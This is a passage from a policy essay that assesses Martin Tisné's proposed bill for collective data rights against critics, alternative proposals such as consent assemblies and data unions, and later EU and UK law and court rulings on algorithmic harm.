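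In *Collective challenges and opportunities in data protection*, Pallero supports the bill's transparency measures but doubts that regulators could enforce them. Many of the region's data protection authorities lack independence and resources, and some countries have no comprehensive law at all. Unless governments fix these basic problems, he warns, new efforts will end up as "novelties for academic discussion". The bill calls for properly funded regulators, but a legislature that has underfunded its data protection authority for years may ignore that clause too. By Tisné's own figures, even European governments had not provided enough experts. Rights that organisations can use without a regulator would help somewhat, although the French experience suggests that such rights also need a court or agency willing to overrule a refusal.

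Luminate's interview with Luis Fernando García, the Mexican campaigner who attacked his country's reliance on consent, led it to ask a harder question about what should happen where the state has to safeguard the public interest but is weak, distrusted or both. Luminate suggested prior consultation and community control of data. These would reduce dependence on a regulator but not remove it, because someone must still stop a company or ministry that skips the consultation. García's comparison with labour law has the same limit, because a ban on slavery protects workers only if a state enforces it.

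Cortés, of the Colombian organisation Linterna Verde, doubts that the CO2 metaphor would persuade people in the region, many of whom showed during the pandemic that privacy was a secondary concern for them. He would draw comparisons from mask-wearing or from local arguments over fracking, public safety or tax evasion. Tisné could easily accept this, since the bill doesn't depend on the metaphor. Cortés's more serious point is that judges tend to treat problems as individual, or at most to see a collective risk as a sum of individual ones, which would leave them unable to address inferred and optimized harms. A new statute would not by itself change this tendency.

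### Collective rights in the wrong hands

Lubin's *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse* (2023) is about collective data rights in general, not Tisné's bill. He borrows the phrase "unjust collectivities" from the political theorist Michael Freeman. A group right requires someone to decide who belongs to the group, and a state can use that power to exclude the minorities the right was supposed to protect. Lubin's main example is China, which invokes the collective claims of sovereignty and non-interference while it tracks Uyghurs through face scans, iris scans and compulsory DNA samples. He also fears that if every society can define data rights for itself, nobody will be able to appeal to a universal minimum.

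Governments can abuse people's data without any new doctrine, as China's did, but a doctrine could give them a respectable excuse. The bill carries less of this risk than some other proposals because it gives no group authority over its members' data. It would let organisations question firms and governments without defining a membership. But an organisation could then claim to speak for people with pattern X without answering to any of them.

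Lubin wants collective rights to supplement individual rights, and complains that some scholars and policymakers treat the two as rivals. Tisné also asks for both, and cites non-discrimination law as an example of the two coexisting. But his claim that machine learning makes refusing consent "meaningless" gives a different impression, and a government looking for reasons to weaken individual rights could quote it.

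### Deciding or bargaining together

The bill relies on public regulation, with citizens contributing to decisions that firms and officials make. Other reformers want people to decide or bargain through their own organizations. *Data protection beyond data rights* examines several of these, including data trusts, cooperatives and unions, and notes that few scholars have studied how they work in practice. Two proposals from 2026 describe such organizations in more detail.

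In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" that would work rather like juries. A regulator or company would ask for consent to use data for a particular purpose. People selected at random to reflect the population would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the request, then accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. A recommendation would need at least 75% agreement. Individuals could opt out of the result, and a new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

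In one invented scenario, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded to other websites years before, and the assembly refuses. Its members include people who never uploaded anything, because they may appear in other people's pictures. Including them directly addresses Tisné's complaint that we are prisoners of other people's consent. But Kyi and colleagues have not tested an assembly, and they acknowledge that one could reduce individual autonomy, take a lot of time and lead companies to try to manipulate it.

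A majority could also approve a use that harms a minority. In the job example, 1,000 of the 10,000 people will have caring duties, so a representative assembly of 100 would include about ten of them. If all ten objected and the other 90 agreed, the proposal would pass. Discussion might change some minds, and Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns. Separate assemblies could help future carers who already know their plans, but not the 320 people whom the software wrongly treats as likely carers, because they don't know that they belong to a group.

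*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a policy brief published by the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation. Viljoen is one of its four contributors. They argue that no regulator can judge every use of data in advance, and that communities disagree about which uses are acceptable. They therefore propose Data Rights Associations, modelled on labour unions, which people could join. The associations would negotiate with technology companies over what data the companies collect, how they use it and what they pay for it.

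An association could require a company to bargain if, for example, 25,000 of its members used the company's product. It could also qualify by showing serious and lasting harm to its members' communities. If the two sides failed to agree, an arbitration panel would choose between their final offers. Payments could go to members alone, but a term such as a ban on selling information to data brokers would apply to all users. People affected by a system's output could join even if none of the data came from them, so the job seeker would be eligible.

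She would still have to know that the software existed. An association might also accept money for data that companies then used against non-members. The rule extending some terms to non-members would only partly prevent this. Cochrane and colleagues themselves want minimum legal protections alongside bargaining.

Both proposals would need a functioning state. Data protection authorities might run the assemblies, and a regulator would certify the associations, so Pallero's objection to the bill applies to them too. The bill could make bargaining more effective, since an association cannot negotiate over pattern X until someone discloses that an employer is using it.

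## How later law and AI policy compare with the proposals

Since July 2020 the EU has adopted three laws that partly match Tisné's proposed bill. The Representative Actions Directive (2020) lets organisations sue on behalf of consumers, the Digital Services Act (2022) regulates online platforms, and the AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems by use. The resemblance is not evidence that the essay influenced them. When the essay appeared, Schaake pointed out that the European Commission's white paper on AI and its data strategy already referred to the common good and the public interest.

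| Demand in the bill | Nearest EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessments | AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessments | Postponed to December 2027, and only for some users |
| | Digital Services Act: yearly risk assessments | In force for the largest platforms |
| Cover partly automated decisions | GDPR, as the SCHUFA ruling reads it | In force |
| | AI Act: right to an explanation | Doubtful before December 2027 |
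| Cover systems without personal data | AI Act | Bans in force, high-risk duties postponed |
| Open code and data | Access for regulators and some researchers | No general public access |
| Public participation | AI Act encourages it | No duty |
| Organisations can act for groups | AI Act complaints, Representative Actions Directive | In force, but court actions are for consumers |

### What the AI Act requires, and when

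The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses and leaves most others alone. It applies whether or not a system processes personal data, which closes one of the gaps Tisné found in the GDPR. It also avoids the circularity in his bill's definition of high-risk algorithms by listing high-risk uses in advance. The list includes filtering job applications, targeting job adverts and assessing creditworthiness, but not housing advertising.

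Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to check the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses such a system to help choose staff will have to tell applicants about it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. These include employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

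The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. On 2 August 2026, national authorities gained powers to enforce the parts of the Act that do apply. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where member states have set up those authorities.

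Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one copy of a recruitment program before the deadline, it can keep selling that program without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

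The EU AI Act's bans have mostly applied since February 2025, and one of them covers Tisné's example of inferred harm. With narrow exceptions, nobody may use AI to sort individuals by sexual orientation based on biometric data such as their faces. Tisné's outline contained nothing so direct. The ban prohibits the inference itself, so nobody has to show that it harmed them. But it covers only biometric data and a short list of sensitive traits. A company that inferred someone's sexual orientation from their browsing history would not break this rule, though it might break the GDPR.

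### Impact assessments

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment comes close to what Tisné proposed. Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation must describe how it will use the system, which people and groups are likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must send the results to the national authority. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public.

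The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket that uses AI to screen job applicants will not have to carry out an assessment. The 2026 amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of the assessments they already make under the GDPR. This saves work, but those assessments focus on the people whose data is processed, so reusing them could easily lead organisations to overlook other people the AI affects.

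The European Parliament wanted affected groups to take part in these assessments, but in the final Act this is only a recommendation in the preamble. The Act often refers to "groups of persons" but never defines the term, and its examples are familiar ones, such as age, disability and ethnicity. Tisné had worried about less obvious groups. In the conversation with Schaake, he imagined an algorithm that picked out people who wore blue shirts, got up early on Saturdays and had been in a certain part of town. Such a category might or might not stand in for race or age. If it did, discrimination law could help. An employer checking its software for bias against women or older people would have no reason to look for bias against such a group.

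The Digital Services Act, already in force, requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services, including their algorithms, create risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, among other things. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. Approved researchers can apply for access to the platforms' non-public data. These rules suit optimized harm well because they require platforms to assess a system's effects on the whole population, without anyone having to come forward as a victim. The 2026 amendment makes them the starting point for assessing AI built into the largest platforms, and its preamble refers to the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

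However, the platforms assess themselves and initially decide what counts as a serious risk. Members of the public have no right to take part. A recruitment company with a few hundred corporate clients is far too small to be covered.

### Who can ask, complain or sue

The AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. This right is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86* lists critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, as the only excluded category. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not the right itself, so a company could argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027.

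Under the AI Act, only the person affected can ask for an explanation, whereas Tisné's bill would have let organisations ask too. The Act's closest equivalent is the right to complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority, even if they are not a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or compensation. The Parliament's version would have given groups of people an explicit right to complain and a right to challenge the authority in court, but negotiators dropped both.

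Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive has allowed approved bodies, such as consumer associations, to ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws. To do so, they need neither a mandate from any consumer nor proof that anyone lost money. The laws covered include the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and, since July 2026, the AI Act. Approved bodies can also seek compensation for consumers who join the claim or, in some countries, for those who do not opt out.

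The directive can help people harmed by an inference through an order to stop an unlawful practice, which protects everyone exposed to it, including people who never knew they were in the group. To get compensation, people must show that they were in the group, which is very hard if it exists only inside the software. The directive also protects only consumers, and a job applicant is not normally acting as one, so she would probably have to rely on employment or discrimination law.

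The EU's Court of Justice has made the GDPR's version of this right, in Article 80(2), more useful. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer federation, it held that an association can sue without identifying a particular victim, and that naming a category or group of people may be enough. The association must still allege that the company's use of data could affect the rights of identifiable people. Article 80(2) still does not cover harm from a system that uses no personal data.

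### Three rulings

Tisné's forecast to Schaake that cases such as *Lloyd v Google* would "fail to stick" came true at the UK Supreme Court in November 2021. Lloyd alleged that Google had secretly tracked iPhone users, and he sought the same sum for each of them without examining individual cases. The court unanimously refused, holding that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for financial loss or distress, not for a breach in itself, so it would need to know what Google had done with each person's data. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim afterwards, but few investors would fund a first stage that produced no damages.

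The ruling concerned an old statute and people whose own data Google had allegedly taken. Someone harmed by an inference from other people's data is in an even weaker position, because she must also discover the inference and prove what harm it caused her.

The EU's Court of Justice moved the other way in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as those others did, which is inference in Tisné's sense. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

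Tisné feared that a loan officer's signature would take a case outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, a signature often will not do so, at least where the officer nearly always follows the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers. Article 22 still has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, and it protects one person at a time against decisions that seriously affect them.

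In February 2025 the court added a right to a usable explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know, in intelligible terms, how the company had used her data to reach the result. Sending her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be. The company could not refuse simply by claiming trade secrets. It had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

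Under this ruling, a rejected job applicant might learn that a different address or work history would have raised her score, but not necessarily how many others the software had rejected for the same reason, or whether the pattern was fair to them. The two EU rulings make it easier for individuals to challenge inferences, but still leave each person to bring a challenge on her own.

### A British test of the legal vacuum

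Tisné's argument implies that people have little protection when an algorithm harms them without using their data. Tennison (2024) tested this in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Tennison runs Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data. The group had commissioned AWO, a British law firm and consultancy, to examine what the law offered in three invented scenarios where the people affected were not the data subjects. AWO completed its analysis in 2023.

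In the first case, London's Metropolitan Police uses software and anonymised crime records to decide where to send patrols. The software sends more officers to areas they already police heavily, where many residents belong to ethnic minorities, and more of those residents are stopped and searched. The police have a legal duty to consider the effect on equality, but can lawfully carry on once they have done so. A resident or local group can ask a court to review the decision, but they must act within three months, would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would get no damages if they won. They may never learn that the software exists, because the police can refuse to disclose how they allocate patrols.

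Remedies are much stronger in the second scenario, where a train company's algorithm raises fares when demand is high, using only anonymised passenger numbers. If the fares were excessive, the competition regulator could investigate. One passenger could also sue on behalf of all the others, who would be included unless they opted out. Damages are calculated for the whole class, so they can be large enough to attract outside investors. This is almost exactly what Lloyd could not do under data protection law. But passengers would struggle to notice the problem, because none of them knows what a normal fare should be. The claim also works only because a train company dominates its routes, so it would not work against an employer that is one of thousands.

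In the third case, a social media company's software removes too many lawful posts, especially posts on LGBTQ+ subjects or in languages other than English. The people harmed include those who would have read them. Britain's Online Safety Act requires large platforms to assess and publish the effects on free expression, and allows certain organisations to make "super-complaints" to the regulator, Ofcom. AWO analysed the Act while it was still a bill and found its limits on excessive removal weak, partly because platforms write their own terms of service. Tennison noted in 2024 that the details of super-complaints were unsettled.

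The law offered some protection in all three cases, but the level of protection had little to do with how serious the harm was. Rail passengers facing high fares had a better claim than residents facing repeated police searches. Tennison also accepts that when a company profiles someone using other people's data, it usually processes some of that person's data too, so individual rights still apply. The gap in protection is therefore narrower than Tisné suggested, though the three cases are hypothetical and concern only one country.

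Tennison concludes that new collective rights are needed. She considers it highly feasible to require consultation with affected communities during impact assessments, because this is already considered good practice, but thinks communities are unlikely to be given control over data. If the law required a community's consent but copied the GDPR's exceptions, all three of her scenarios could go ahead without that consent, since policing is a public task, moderation is a legal obligation and surge pricing is arguably a legitimate interest. Her priorities are wider impact assessments, collective redress and more transparency, which are close to what Tisné sought in 2020 and 2021.

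### Harm from lawful systems

Tennison's scenarios each have an identifiable system and a recognisable group of victims. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), is concerned with effects that have neither. The Board argues that EU rules are not designed for harm that builds up when millions of people use lawful AI products over a long time. In one of its examples, a user pauses on a video about weight loss and then sees more and more extreme dieting videos, none of which need break any law.

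The board finds that the Digital Services Act recognises such risks but sets no threshold at which regulators must act if nothing illegal has happened. The AI Act covers listed high-risk uses and manipulation that causes significant harm. Product safety law focuses on defects or identifiable injuries. No authority has overall responsibility for long-term effects on society, so each can reasonably leave them to another.

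A case the board mentions shows that the existing rules can go further than this suggests. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over the potentially addictive design of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The Commission had objected to the app's design rather than to illegal videos. But the case involved one feature from one company, whereas the board is mainly worried about the combined effect of many services.

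The evidence of harm is also less certain than the legal analysis. Kommerskollegium cites large experiments on Facebook that changed how people voted or the emotions they expressed, but the average effects were very small. The board acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of filter bubbles and that it has not measured any effect on trade. It wants regulators to specify how the Digital Services Act applies to influence on behaviour and to get better access to data, but it does not ask for a new law.

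Its comparison of data to chemicals is more helpful than Tisné's comparison to CO2, because the effect of a chemical, like that of data, depends on how people use it. Early EU chemical laws dealt with particular substances and hazards, and later ones dealt with the combined risks from many substances and uses.

### From regulating AI to funding it

Tisné's work has moved towards building alternatives to commercial AI. He went on to run the AI Collaborative, an initiative of the Omidyar Group, and served as envoy for public interest AI to France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. There he helped launch Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies with initial commitments of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI set out to widen access to good datasets in fields such as health, pay for open-source tools, and develop ways to measure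 AI's effects on society and the environment.

In 2020, Tisné told Schaake that reformers needed "a home" where people with technical knowledge could work with those responsible for enforcement. He thought the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, then a new body set up by governments, might become one if it could also work with companies and civil society. He also praised experiments with data trusts in India. Current AI is a similar coalition with much more money, and it shares the essay's premise that data is most valuable when combined.

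Enforcement has become less prominent in Tisné's proposals. In 2020 he summed up his bill as clear transparency, public participation and "realistic sanctions when things go wrong". A fund can support the first two but cannot impose sanctions, and one partly backed by Google is an unlikely substitute for a regulator. The change of emphasis does not mean that he has given up on regulation. But public alternatives do not remove the problem he described, since an insurer could misuse a pattern learned from a public health dataset as easily as one from a private dataset.
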